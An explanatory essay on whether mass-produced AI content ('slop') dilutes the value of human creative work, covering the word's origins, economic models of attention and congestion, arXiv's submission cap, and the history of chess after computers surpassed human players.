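# Does machine-generated content lower the value of human creative work and competition?

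## What the slop argument claims

Generative AI turns short written instructions into text, pictures, music or video. It has brought the cost of producing them close to zero, and people now publish its output in enormous amounts. Critics call much of that output "slop", meaning content that is mass-produced with AI, with little expense or care, and shown to people who did not ask for it. The slop argument is that the sheer amount of this content lowers the value of every item, including those made by humans.

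### The word and its spread

Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace the word "slop" to about 1400 and to Old English roots for dung and slime. It came to mean animal feed and refuse. In the 2010s, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, applied it to films and other entertainment they thought lazy and all alike. According to *Notes on slop*, an essay in an etymology newsletter, the word was first applied to media through "goyslop", an antisemitic term for low-quality entertainment that Jews supposedly made to placate the masses. *Slop ecology*, from the same newsletter, dates that term to the late 2010s. Li and Banks found "slop" on 4chan as early as February 2010, so it is unclear which usage came first.

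People began applying the word to AI content after the image generators of 2022. It was still slang in January 2024, when a *Rolling Stone* reporter used "AI-generated slop" to translate "synthetic information". *Word* (O'Toole, 2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, includes this among its early citations. On 6 May 2024 an X user called deepfates wrote that "slop" was becoming for AI content what "spam" had become for email. Two days later the software developer Simon Willison spread the remark in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), where he called it rude to share AI output that nobody had reviewed. He reported telling the *Guardian* that month that he hoped the word would, like "spam", make clear to people that this was bad behaviour. By June the term had appeared in The New York Times, in *First came spam. Now, with AI, we've got slop*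 (2024), and a year later the Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense.

People have never agreed on what counts as slop. Willison reserves the word for AI content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", so the label depends on how someone shares the content. Cambridge's definition is based on very low quality. In *Why Slop Matters*, which defends slop as a subject worth studying, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) identify it by superficial competence, little effort and ease of mass production. Belshaw, in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, doubts that any of the three fits most of the AI content people meet. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason objects instead that a special word for bad output shields the rest from criticism, when the public already takes "AI" to mean unwanted content. In practice the insult has widened, and Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* describes people applying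 it to all things AI. The choice of definition matters for the argument because anyone who defines slop as worthless has settled part of the question before examining any market.

To learn what ordinary people mean by "AI slop", Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase from six Reddit forums, dated January 2023 to early October 2025. Li read them alongside the pictures and videos they discussed and sorted the remarks into themes, and Banks checked the sorting. One post could count under several themes.

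| Theme | Posts and comments | Most common strands |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Distorted bodies, faces and spelling (108); cruelty and other moral offences (92) |
| Platforms pushing it on people | 110 | Crowded, repetitive feeds (43); the site getting worse (41) |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming particular people or companies (60) |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoying it (68); missing the older internet (12) |

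Most of the complaints concern bad content. About one post in twelve mentions crowded feeds, and the fear that slop crowds out genuine creators is one of several worries in a group of 25 posts. In another 35 posts, users object to content simply because a machine made it. Users who liked the message of one AI picture, for example, asked whether a human artist could redraw it. From these posts, Li and Banks derive a definition of slop as AI content that audiences contest, that has built-in defects and that platforms' incentives make possible. Their search phrase selected people who already use the label, on forums for discussing such topics, so the counts indicate what prompts people to call something slop but are a poor guide to how common each view is among the public.

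### The argument in steps

The economic claim needs more than the insult. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Software cuts the cost of producing a song, picture, video or book to almost nothing.
2. People therefore produce far more of them.
3. The hours and money that audiences spend do not grow at the same pace.
4. The average item therefore receives less attention and less money, an effect known as dilution.
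5. Human-made items are among those items, so they receive less too.
6. Human creative activity is therefore worth less.

Few people dispute the first two steps. Platforms have added to the pressure. Li and Banks note that TikTok pays creators largely for views and that YouTube has built a video generator into its short-video service. Step 3 is open to challenge. Kommers and colleagues hold that people collectively want more content than humans can supply, because someone may want something so specific that no human would find it worth making, and that AI can fill this gap. If so, some machine-made items attract new attention instead of drawing on the existing stock. But an hour spent on a made-to-order story still takes an hour from something else, though that may be sleep or television.

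The move from step 4 to step 5 hides a gap, which a little arithmetic brings out. Let audiences have *A* hours to give, let there be *H* human-made works, and let machine-made items take a share *s* of the hours. The average human work then receives

*A*(1 − *s*) / *H*.

The effect on human works depends on the share of attention that machine-made items capture, not on how many there are. A million items that nobody opens sharply lower the average over all items but take no attention from human works. If machine-made items take a share *s* of attention and total attention grows by a factor *g*, a fixed number of human works lose attention on average only when *g*(1 − *s*) is below 1. If machines took 20 per cent of the hours, total hours would have to grow by 25 per cent to keep the average for human works unchanged. The same calculation works for money.

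Some AI-made content seems to find no buyers, while some draws a large audience. Tangermann (2026) reported in *The Economy Has Spoken* that sellers were flooding CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, with AI-made items that nobody was buying, and took this as a sign that AI was not repricing the market. Li and Banks describe a one-minute AI video with 186.5 million views, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat. Some of the Reddit users they studied suspected that bots inflate such numbers, but bots probably don't account for all of that video's views.

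Items that nobody opens can still do harm by making good ones harder to find. A buyer who has to scroll past forty useless models to reach a good one loses time and may give up first. Scientific American notes that content now costs its maker almost nothing to produce, while everyone else has to spend attention on it and deal with the doubt it creates. This harm occurs through discovery, the ways people find works, such as search, rankings and recommendations. It depends heavily on how well a particular shop or platform sorts its stock.

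### Bad quality and sheer quantity

The slop argument combines two different complaints. The first is about quality: machine-made items are bad, waste people's time, and make people distrust whatever they come across. An article in the magazine Dazed gives the example of news images: when convincing fakes are abundant, viewers also doubt real footage, and officials can then dismiss genuine pictures as AI-generated.

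The other complaint would stand even if every item were good. *In defense of slop*, on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a case where a few minutes' effort yields a hundred videos that could entertain eighty people out of a hundred. Someone could then capture attention and money with far less work than before, and the worry is about where the attention goes.

As the software improves, the complaint about quality may weaken, but the complaint about quantity gets stronger. Li and Banks expect that some of the defects their posters listed may fade with better tools. But good machine-made videos take up a larger share of people's hours than bad ones do. Someone who answers the slop argument by pointing out how good AI songs have become therefore rebuts the complaint about quality but supports the one about quantity.

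The historical comparison has the same problem. Scientific American compares AI to Grub Street, the London district where poor writers churned out pamphlets and hack journalism in the early 1700s, and to the roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas that ran non-stop shows in America by 1908. Both produced a great deal of rubbish. But Samuel Johnson earned an early living among the Grub Street writers, and the demand for films to fill the cheap cinemas helped build the film industry's infrastructure. On this view, original work stands out more clearly against a background of sameness. That is a fair answer to the complaint about quality, but it is weaker if the AI-generated work is good, because the contrast depends on the background being dull. Grub Street writers were also paid, however badly, whereas a person with a video generator can produce the modern equivalent without hiring any writers.

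A separate claim is that machine imitation takes meaning away from human work even when no maker loses a sale. This claim needs different evidence, about how audiences respond.

### Five things that "value" can mean

Step 6 moves from money and attention to worth. People on both sides shift between at least five meanings of "worth" here.

*Revenue per work* is what a song or picture earns. Dilution bears on it directly.

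*Total benefit to audiences* is the value people get from all the works together. Economists measure part of it as consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Total benefit can rise while revenue per work collapses. If a reader would have paid ten dollars for a novel but gets it for free, she is ten dollars better off and the author earns nothing.

A third matter is what a work means to its audience. In *A note on the threat to art from AI*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) takes up a thought of Carrie Jenkins's. He writes that when he contemplates Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, he is considering both a pretty object, which an AI might also produce, and something that came out of a person's intention, struggle and particular life. If the value of art lies partly in that process, a machine-made lookalike leaves that value intact. Bertram says he found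 this comforting at first.

*Standing* is the reputation or rank that a work brings its maker. It may depend on how rare the maker's skill is. When anyone can produce a competent portrait in ten seconds, being able to paint one is less impressive, whatever the portrait sells for.

*The worth of the activity to the person doing it* would remain if nobody else ever saw the result, but some question even this. Manovich (2026), in *The Future of Art?*, asks whether making art is still meaningful when AI can often do it as well as people or better, and suggests that people may gradually stop making it.

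An answer about one of these may not settle the others. Bertram's thought about Van Gogh doesn't help an illustrator who has lost half her commissions, and the reader's free novel doesn't help a novelist's reputation. But the five affect one another in practice. A person who can no longer earn a living from drawing has less time to enjoy it or to become good enough for anyone to admire.

The best-known reply to the slop argument is that people still play chess and watch human champions, decades after computers overtook the strongest human players. On this view, if a superior and nearly free machine did not make human chess worthless, cheap machine-made songs and pictures need not make human art worthless either. The comparison is relevant to standing, spectators' interest and the pleasure of playing, but not to the income of someone who sells stock photographs to buyers who want a picture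 of a handshake and do not care who took it.

### Is slop a scapegoat?

Mat Dryhurst, an artist who has worked with AI for a decade with Holly Herndon, thinks the complaint about slop blames the wrong culprit. *Why 'AI Slop' Is an Easy Scapegoat* (Dryhurst, 2026), his July essay for *Vice*, argues that half the energy now going into complaints about slop would do more good if people spent it imagining other ways to appreciate art. He explained his reasoning at more length in *Who Shapes Culture?*, an interview with Meier for the magazine *Sleek*. He defines slop as "the media that attention networks prompt humans to make", which doesn't require AI. People have spent years making whatever they think Instagram or Twitter will reward, and in his view most fears about AI are really fears about businesses that depend on holding attention.

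People less enthusiastic about the technology also support this diagnosis. In *You can’t understand ‘AI slop’ without understanding engagement farming*, Carrigan argues that creators had long since learned to get as much engagement as possible at the lowest possible cost, and that AI lowered the cost. Carrigan rejects the idea that an outside force swamped healthy platforms. Similarly, the Reddit users in Li and Banks's study often blamed recommendation systems, advertisers and executives. In *Opinionated software*, a podcast episode by The Culture Journalist, Dryhurst and the hosts discuss a practical worry behind the dispute, which is that blanket bans on AI art and music are bad for artists, some of whom use the tools with care.

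Critics answer that slop is more than a symptom of the attention economy. In *Eating the Future*, the AI researcher Kate Crawford calls it both waste and fuel, because companies train models on material from the internet, the models' output spreads online, and companies then train later models on that output. Platforms also sell advertising against slop, pay people to make it and supply the tools. On this account, AI is not blameless even if the attention economy is the real cause. Whatever the cause, human works lose attention if machine-made ones take it.

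Dryhurst concedes more on the central point than his title suggests. He told Meier that once "infinity machines" exist, the craft of producing any single image or song loses much of its value, so artists should move "upstream" and design the models, rules and systems that produce images. Spencer Kornhaber, who followed Dryhurst and Herndon for The Atlantic's *What AI Will Do to Art* (August 2026), came to nearly the opposite view after seeing an exhibition in Venice that they helped to curate. Many of the works made him think a lot and feel little, and he concluded that the details of an individual work matter more when media are infinite. The two men are partly talking about different things, since Dryhurst's remark concerns skill in producing a single item and Kornhaber's concerns the finished work's effect on a viewer.

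Kornhaber reports that Dryhurst also expects a flood of machine-made entertainment to overwhelm the attention economy and the most cynical creators to lose their influence, because AI can now imitate influencers, rage-baiters and hack songwriters. In this forecast, people will then ask AI systems for what they want, and art that friends make together may come to matter more than what celebrities sell. Kornhaber doubts it, partly because chatbots flatter their users in ways that look designed to keep them, and partly because doing away with the idea of the author could become a reason to pay artists even less. The forecast also depends on dilution being real, since cynical creators will lose influence only if machine-made items take attention away from them. Dryhurst has not identified anything that would prevent sincere creators from losing attention too.

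## The economics of cheap supply and limited attention

The idea that things lose value as they become plentiful is much older than computers. In 1776 Adam Smith wondered why water, which people need to live, costs almost nothing while diamonds, which they don't need, cost a great deal. A century later economists explained this by distinguishing a good's total value from its marginal value, the value of one more unit. The first litre of water each day keeps a person alive, the tenth washes the dishes and the two-hundredth goes on the lawn. One litre is as good as another, so nobody pays more for any of them than the last one is worth. Diamonds are so rare that even the last one goes to somebody who will pay a lot for it.

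Each unit of a good can become almost worthless while the whole supply is worth more than ever. How far this applies to songs and pictures depends on how interchangeable they are. If a company needs a photograph of a handshake and any will do, a large supply pushes the price of each one towards the cost of making one more. A reader waiting for her favourite novelist's next book will pay about the same for it however many other novels come out, but those novels can still take up the time she would have spent reading it.

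Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described the scarcity of attention in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", much as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. He concluded that a new computer or department relieves an overloaded organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that rule, AI saves attention when it condenses forty reports into one page, but uses it up when it expands a single idea into forty pages.

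### Congestion, and arXiv's attempt to ration

*Information Congestion* (Simon Anderson and André de Palma, 2009) models what happens when nobody charges for attention, using junk mail, spam and telemarketing as examples. Suppose a person receives forty messages a day and opens twenty, so each has an even chance of being opened. A forty-first message lowers every sender's chance to 20 in 41. Because the person still opens only twenty, any attention the new sender gains comes from the others. The new sender ignores their loss and sends the message if the expected revenue covers the cost of sending, which is true of almost any message when sending is nearly free.

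In the model, people also open fewer messages when the average message gets worse, so junk reduces the total attention available as well as competing for it. Raising the cost of sending can therefore benefit senders of worthwhile messages, because it drives out the senders with the least to gain.

arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, ran into this problem in 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced arXiv's response. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of roughly 10 per cent a year over the first eight years and 40 per cent a year over the last two. September's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, more than one for every five papers. Before AI, Boboris explains, the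 time it takes to write a paper limited how many one person could submit, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond that. From 1 October each person may submit two papers per calendar month, a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI and improves its moderation.

A cap of this kind limits how many papers an author can post, whereas Anderson and de Palma's remedy works through price. A fee would discourage authors who expect little from their papers, but it would also keep out good researchers who can't afford it. A cap avoids that problem but applies to good and bad papers alike. Someone with three important results in a month has to hold one back, even though someone with a single worthless paper can still post it. Rejected papers also count towards an author's limit. The cell biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace at which science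 enters the record should depend on how much science people are doing, but now depends on how much time moderators have.

The cap may not restrain the total much either. It applies to whoever submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to avoid it by having different co-authors submit. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, the first month under the rule. At two papers each, 21,000 people could submit that many. The rule limits the most prolific authors but doesn't prevent growth from more people each writing a little more. October's total might have been higher without the cap, but one month is too short to tell.

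### Stolen sales and lucky hits

Rationing makes sense only if the extra works do more harm than good. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, by Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston (1986), explains when that happens. A seller who enters a market counts all of the new product's revenue as a gain, though some of it is business stealing, meaning sales taken from existing products. Suppose a novelist puts $10,000 worth of time into a book that earns $12,000, and $9,000 of that comes from readers who would otherwise have bought another novel. The novelist gains $2,000 and other novelists lose $9,000. Together they lose $7,000, so the book is a net benefit only if it is worth over $7,000 more to readers than they paid for it. Too many sellers enter when products are close copies, because readers gain little from another one, but too few can enter when products differ enough that readers would gain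 a lot.

Cheap production changes this calculation. A machine-written novel that costs $10 to make wastes very little, but people keep entering the market as long as each can expect to earn back $10. A thousand of them may therefore spend $10,000 to divide $10,000 in sales. If competition also lowers prices, sellers have less revenue to divide and readers keep the difference.

The opposing argument is that cheaper production leads to more hits, because nobody can reliably predict which works people will like. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel made this argument about recorded music in 2018, after digital tools had made songs cheap to record and sell. Record companies reject some songs that would have been hits, and cheap recording allows those songs to be released anyway. If the companies could identify every hit in advance, cheap recording would add only songs they had rightly rejected. The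 songs that fail do little harm if listeners can ignore them.

AI may change each work's chance of success as well as the number of works. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) point out in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that machine-made works would add nothing at the top if they were all mediocre in the same way, but would add a great deal if they were as varied as human ones. They illustrate a middle case in which the number of works rises from 200,000 before AI to a million afterwards. Quality, by which they mean whatever makes people buy, keeps the same spread, but its average falls by half a standard deviation.

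If quality follows the same bell curve, these numbers imply that works at least two standard deviations above the old average increase from about 4,550 to 6,210, while those at least three standard deviations above it fall from about 270 to 233. Five times as many attempts therefore give audiences more good works but slightly fewer outstanding ones, because in the extreme tail of a bell curve even a small drop in the average can outweigh a large increase in the number of works. With a smaller drop, or a wider spread in quality among the machine-made works, the number of outstanding works would rise too. The argument from unpredictability is sound, but it does not guarantee that many more works will include more outstanding ones.

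### A worked example

The logit model, a standard description of how people choose among many alternatives, makes it possible to calculate the audience's gain and the makers' loss together. Reimers and Waldfogel give the formula for consumer surplus per person, which is proportional to

ln(1 + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + …),

where each *w* is the number *e* raised to the quality of one work. The 1 stands for doing something else altogether. The share of people who choose a given work is its own *w* divided by everything inside the brackets.

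If 100 human works each have a *w* of 0.05, they add up to 5, so surplus is ln 6, or 1.79, and each work attracts 0.05/6 of the audience, or 0.833 per cent. Adding 200 machine-made works with a *w* of 0.005 each raises the total by 1. Surplus rises to ln 7, or 1.95, a gain of 8.6 per cent, while each human work's share falls to 0.05/7, or 0.714 per cent, a loss of 14 per cent. Machine-made works can therefore leave audiences better off and human makers worse off in the same market.

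The 200 new machine-generated works attract 14.3 per cent of people. Most of that audience, 11.9 percentage points, comes from human works, and only 2.4 points come from people who would have been doing something else. The average share per work, across all 300 works, falls by about two-thirds, far more than the share of any individual human work.

The example leaves prices unchanged and keeps all 100 human works in the market. Suppose their makers had been only just breaking even with a share of 0.833 per cent each. After the machine-made works arrived, some makers would have to give up, and the rest would recover their old share once 20 had left. The remaining 80 works would add up to 4 and the machine-made works to 1, so surplus would return to ln 6 and the audience's gain would disappear. Whether audiences gain in the long run therefore depends partly on how many human makers can afford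 to lose income, or like the work enough to carry on anyway.

The logit model also overstates the value of variety. It treats each new work as another chance to suit somebody's taste, so even a near-duplicate raises surplus. A nested logit reduces this problem by treating works of the same kind as closer substitutes. Using this model, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised surplus from Amazon's new ebooks by about 7 per cent in 2025.

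A more serious omission is the effort of searching. Each person in the example sees all 300 works without effort and picks the best. The machine-made works added 0.15 to a surplus of 1.79, so if the time and irritation of searching through them outweigh that gain, people are worse off than before.

The loss is larger when people see only some of the available works. Suppose each person sees 30 works picked at random. Before machine-made works enter the market, all 30 are human-made, and surplus is ln 2.5, or 0.92. Afterwards, a typical selection contains ten human works and twenty machine-made ones. Surplus falls to ln 1.6, or 0.47, and the human works lose nearly half their audience.

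| Market | Surplus | Each human work's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human works, all seen | 1.79 | 0.83% |
| 200 machine works added, all seen | 1.95 | 0.71% |
| 200 machine works added, 20 human makers quit | 1.79 | 0.83% |
| 100 human works, 30 seen at random | 0.92 | 0.60% |
| 200 machine works added, 30 seen at random | 0.47 | 0.31% |

No real platform shows people works at random. A perfect ranking would put the most suitable works first and turn the loss back into a gain. Most platforms fall between random display and perfect ranking. With the same 300 works, the machine-made ones raise surplus by 8.6 per cent or cut it by almost half, depending on how people find works.

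### When buyers cannot tell who made it

Search is harder still when a work's origin is hidden. George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a hand-drawn portrait and $20 for a machine-made one, but cannot tell them apart, and half of the portraits on a website are hand-drawn. A buyer will offer no more than $60, the average of the two prices. Artists who need $70 to cover their time will stop selling there. The remaining portraits are then worse on average, so buyers offer less and more artists leave. Eventually only the $20 portraits may be left, although some buyers would have paid an artist's price.

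Buyers can see whether a portrait is good before they pay, so this problem arises only if they care who drew it or if defects show up later. A travel guide, for example, can have a good cover but wrong information about trains. Sellers can avoid the problem with a reputation, free samples or a label that buyers trust, but buyers soon stop trusting a label that is easy to fake. Platforms also affect what buyers know. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated content but does not pass this information on to customers.

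### Two models of a flooded market

Two recent models combine congestion with changes in the quality of AI tools. Tianxin Zou of the University of Florida built one with Zijun Shi and Yue Wu for the *Journal of Marketing Research*. The university's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026) describes this model, in which AI lets novices enter a content market and the tools improve from poor to expert. While the tools are middling, novices fill the market and recommendation systems with barely acceptable work. Consumers have to search harder for good work, and professionals are harder to find, so both groups lose. Once the tools are good enough, consumers find better work more often, and professionals gain by using AI on work that was already good. The researchers recommend that platforms label AI content so that people who want professional work can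 find it directly.

On this account the congestion could be temporary, but better tools also bring stronger competition. Professionals benefit only if AI improves their own work enough to offset that competition. Zou advises them to learn to use AI while watching whether their audiences like the result.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, make different assumptions. In their model, AI costs 5 per cent as much as human work but cannot exceed 65 per cent of the best human quality. The cost of human work rises with the square of its quality. Quality is therefore very cheap up to the AI's ceiling and suddenly expensive above it, which is what they mean by "non-convex". All consumers, including those who buy only human work, also face a search penalty that grows with the amount of AI content.

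In this model, the least skilled people leave the market, those in the middle use AI, and only the most skilled go on working by hand. Those in the middle could make work slightly better than the machine's, but they would bear the full cost of making it by hand for a slightly higher price, so using AI is more profitable. Zhang and Zhang simulate a market of 1,000 consumers before and after AI. The share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4 to 48.2 per cent, and consumer surplus roughly quadruples. Human sellers' share falls only from 14.4 to 12.8 per cent, but their price drops from 2.32 to 2.00, so their revenue falls by about 23 per cent. Most of the people who buy AI content bought nothing before. The paper also reports a 72.3 per cent fall in the average price, but its own prices and market shares imply a fall of about 42 per cent.

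The paper's second simulation has 50 human creators and three AI models over 200 periods. Nearly all of the humans disappear between periods 40 and 60, and about 18 per cent survive by moving into more creative work. Zhang and Zhang used an automated search to find settings under which some humans, but not all, would survive, so these results are not a forecast. They also chose the strength of the search penalty so that more AI content would help up to a point and then do harm. With a weak penalty, total welfare, which counts sellers' profits as well as consumer surplus, keeps rising as AI content increases, and with a strong one it falls sharply. The model shows that either outcome is possible, but not which one real platforms are heading for.

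Zhang and Zhang propose a tax on each piece of AI output equal to the search costs it imposes on everyone else. In their formula, each additional piece adds less to those costs, so the right tax is highest on the first items and close to zero in a market already flooded with AI output. This result follows from the curve they chose for the penalty. On a platform whose moderators can handle only a limited number of items, each addition may instead do more harm than the last. They also suggest labels verifying that a work's maker is human, which would spare buyers of human work most of the searching.

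Zou's team and Zhang and Zhang disagree about what happens as AI gets better. In the model from Zou's team, better machines relieve the congestion. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the penalty depends only on volume, so excellent works crowd the market as much as bad ones. Human makers keep a place in that model because they can produce something machines cannot, but if the best work machines can produce improves, fewer people can work profitably above that level.

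### Does scarcity move to people?

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that human work could keep a market even if that ceiling disappears, because the value of some goods and services depends partly on a human having provided them. He calls these the relational sector, which includes live performance and craft as well as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. One of his examples is Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Customers stayed longer when they found ceramic cups and handwritten notes.

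The argument rests mainly on income effects, changes in what people buy as they become richer. Suppose a household spends $20,000 on things machines can make and $20,000 on services from people. If the price of the machine-made things halves and the household wants no more of them, it has $10,000 left over. If it spends that on services, their share of its spending rises from a half to three-quarters. Similarly, the share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent now, because food became cheap and people can eat only so much. Imas cites Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated in 2021 that income effects account for over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors.

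Baumol's cost disease adds to the effect. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did when it was written, even though wages elsewhere have risen many times over as workers became more productive. Musicians' pay has to keep up or they will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. This is usually bad for buyers, but Imas sees it as useful because an expensive sector that still needs people absorbs spending and jobs.

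People also have to want human work when a machine could do the same job. Imas argues that much of desire is comparative, meaning that people want what others want and cannot have, and that such wants are hard to satisfy. Experiments he ran with Graelin Mandel suggest that being one of a kind adds less value to an AI-made print than to a human-made one.

He limits the claim in several ways. It is about how spending and jobs divide between sectors, and labour's share of total income may still fall. It fits rich countries best, and the outlook may be worse for countries that depend on making commodities for them. Land, energy and computing power may also take a large part of people's income.

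In a comment beneath the essay, the economist Philip Trammell questions whether rising incomes will have the effect Imas expects. The rich have apparently spent a larger share than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then. Yet performers' share of spending is still close to zero, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. AI will speed up such inventions, and Imas's model leaves them out. What billionaires buy today is therefore weak evidence of what everyone will buy once they are as rich and have new things to choose from. Imas had answered in the essay that he and Trammell are asking different questions, since he is asking where spending and jobs go when commodities become cheap. Trammell's question matters at least as much to a musician deciding whether to stay in the profession.

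Even if Imas is right about the whole sector, the typical creator may not benefit. He counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational work, but most of them are teachers, carers, waiters and others who don't produce creative works. When people object that not everyone can be an artist, he replies that nobody needs to be Picasso, only someone whose involvement makes a product feel made for the buyer. An illustrator who has lost her commissions might find work in a school or a restaurant, but that would not restore the market for illustrations.

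How much creators gain from a taste for human work depends a lot on whether they sell copies or time. A recording of a famous singer can reach everyone who wants it, so a taste for human singers could mostly benefit a few stars. Comparative desire makes this worse, because scarcity adds little to the price of an unknown painter's only canvas if nobody else wants it. But a wedding singer can perform at only one wedding at a time, so couples who want a human singer have to spread their money over many singers. The same is true of private lessons and portraits from life. The relational argument is much stronger for these creators than for someone who uploads songs or sells stock pictures.

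People who offer live and made-to-order work may face dilution too, since those who lose their income from selling copies will look for the same work. If spending on this work grows by half while the number of people offering it doubles, each earns a quarter less on average.

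## Chess since computers overtook the champions

Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer than any painter or songwriter has. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. In 1996 he beat Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, by 4–2. IBM then doubled its processing power, and in May 1997 Kasparov lost the New York rematch, which *Newsweek* had billed as "The Brain's Last Stand", by 3½–2½.

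### What people predicted in 1997

The public has not lost interest in chess, though Kasparov (2010) recalls that many people expected it to once a machine played better than humans. Others expected a computer to solve the game by working out the result of perfect play from the first move, as a program later did for draughts, but none has. Chess programs still kept improving and became common in homes. By 2010 a $50 program for a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess. Edmonds (2018) reports in *Escaping checkmate* that by 2018 phone apps could outclass the best of them.

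Some people answered the pessimists by pointing out that runners still race although cars are faster. Kasparov calls this analogy spurious because computers have changed how well people play chess, while cars do nothing to improve anyone's running. Computers also create a cheating problem in chess that cars don't create in running, because a computer small enough to hide in a pocket can beat a grandmaster.

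Kasparov kept his job after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. He remained champion until 2000, when he lost to another human, Vladimir Kramnik, and he was still the world's top-rated player when he retired in 2005. Yet almost thirty years after the Deep Blue match, in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) calls himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine. IBM shut down Deep Blue soon after the match, and other computer-chess projects lost their sponsors.

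### A slump and then a boom

In 2005, chess seemed to be losing popularity in the United States. A New York Times opinion piece opened by declaring American chess in crisis, while poker had high-stakes tournaments on prime-time television. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow suggested on his blog that people had lost interest because computers had become better than humans. Chess was booming when he returned to the subject in Computational Complexity's *Chess is Back* (2020).

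Fortnow attributed the boom to lockdowns and to *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix series about a fictional American champion of the 1960s. People also commonly credit players who broadcast their games on Twitch, a live-streaming site, to viewers who had never followed a tournament.

Growth continued after the lockdowns ended. Chess.com, the largest chess website, had a million members in 2010 and ten million in 2014, according to *Chess Stats* (2025), its statistics page. It reached 100 million in December 2022 and 250 million early in 2026. In *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026), the company links the recent growth to Gukesh Dommaraju of India, who became the youngest world champion in 2024, to the first chess event at the Esports World Cup in 2025, and to a Netflix documentary about the Hungarian grandmaster Judit Polgár.

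Daily use is better evidence of interest than these registrations. Chess.com reported in *The Board Report* (2026) that it had 9.7 million average daily users in the first quarter of 2026, 17.7 per cent more than a year earlier. They played 2.6 billion games, up 14.5 per cent, which is about 29 million a day. *State of Chess*, the company's summary of a broadcast that March, counts 23,035,551 games between two humans on 17 February, so some of the 29 million were probably against programs. Many people also play on Lichess, a free rival with more than 7 billion rated games in its open database. The database grows by roughly 100 million games a month, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026).

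The registration total includes second accounts and the accounts of people who played three games after watching a television series and never came back. The total hardly ever falls, and it rose from just over 225 million in September 2025 to just over 252 million at the end of March 2026. The company's quarterly figures imply about 28 million new registrations over that period, so the company seems to remove very few accounts from the total when people leave. On an average day, fewer than 4 per cent of the accounts are in use.

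Daily use has also grown much more slowly than membership. Chess.com had about ten million active members on one busy day in January 2023, soon after its hundred-millionth registration. Registrations have since risen to two and a half times that number, and daily use has clearly not grown as much, though a one-day peak isn't directly comparable with a quarterly average.

### What the timing can show

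The slump that Fortnow noticed came in 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and the boom came in 2020, twenty-three years after it. Chess engines, the programs that play and analyse chess, got stronger throughout, yet chess was far more popular in 2020 than in 2005. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that being outplayed by machines is enough to make people lose interest.

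The popularity of chess since Deep Blue is much weaker evidence against smaller harms than against large ones. American interest in chess had grown with the success of Bobby Fischer, who won the world title in 1972, and it would probably have declined after he stopped playing even without Deep Blue. In 2020, the pandemic and a hit series could easily have outweighed a moderate loss of interest caused by engines. Nobody can observe how large that boom would have been without engines. It might have been larger, or smaller if engines helped make chess easier to learn and follow.

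The membership figures can't settle this either. They begin too late to show what happened around 1997, and some of the growth came from people who used to play in clubs or at home and moved to a website.

### Who watches engines play?

Chess engines have their own tournaments. In August 2018, about two dozen programs began a month of uninterrupted play on Chess.com's servers. Each program had fifteen minutes per game, and the free program Stockfish won the 200-game final. Wilkenfeld's *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* describes the Twitch broadcast, where viewers could see the moves each program was considering. An editor at Chess.com told Wilkenfeld that the engine Leela Chess Zero had gained many fans because it plays superhuman chess in a human way.

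Audience figures for computer chess events are hard to find, so they can't be compared exactly with those for human events, which are large. Edmonds reports that Chess.com recorded 14 million page views for the 2016 title match between Magnus Carlsen and Sergey Karjakin. In the first quarter of 2026, people watched 3.9 million hours of the company's broadcasts, and its page for the Tata Steel Chess tournament had more than 1.2 million visits. The final of its Speed Chess Championship in London sold out, with double the audience of the previous final in Paris.

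Gukesh's title defense against Javokhir Sindarov, which began in Geneva in November 2026, attracted considerable attention outside the chess press. Writers focused on the players' youth, the psychological strain of a title match and Sindarov's personality, according to ChessBase's *World Chess Championship* (2026), a review of the coverage. Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026) presented the 14 games as the possible start of a rivalry, a kind of preview that is difficult to write about two programs.

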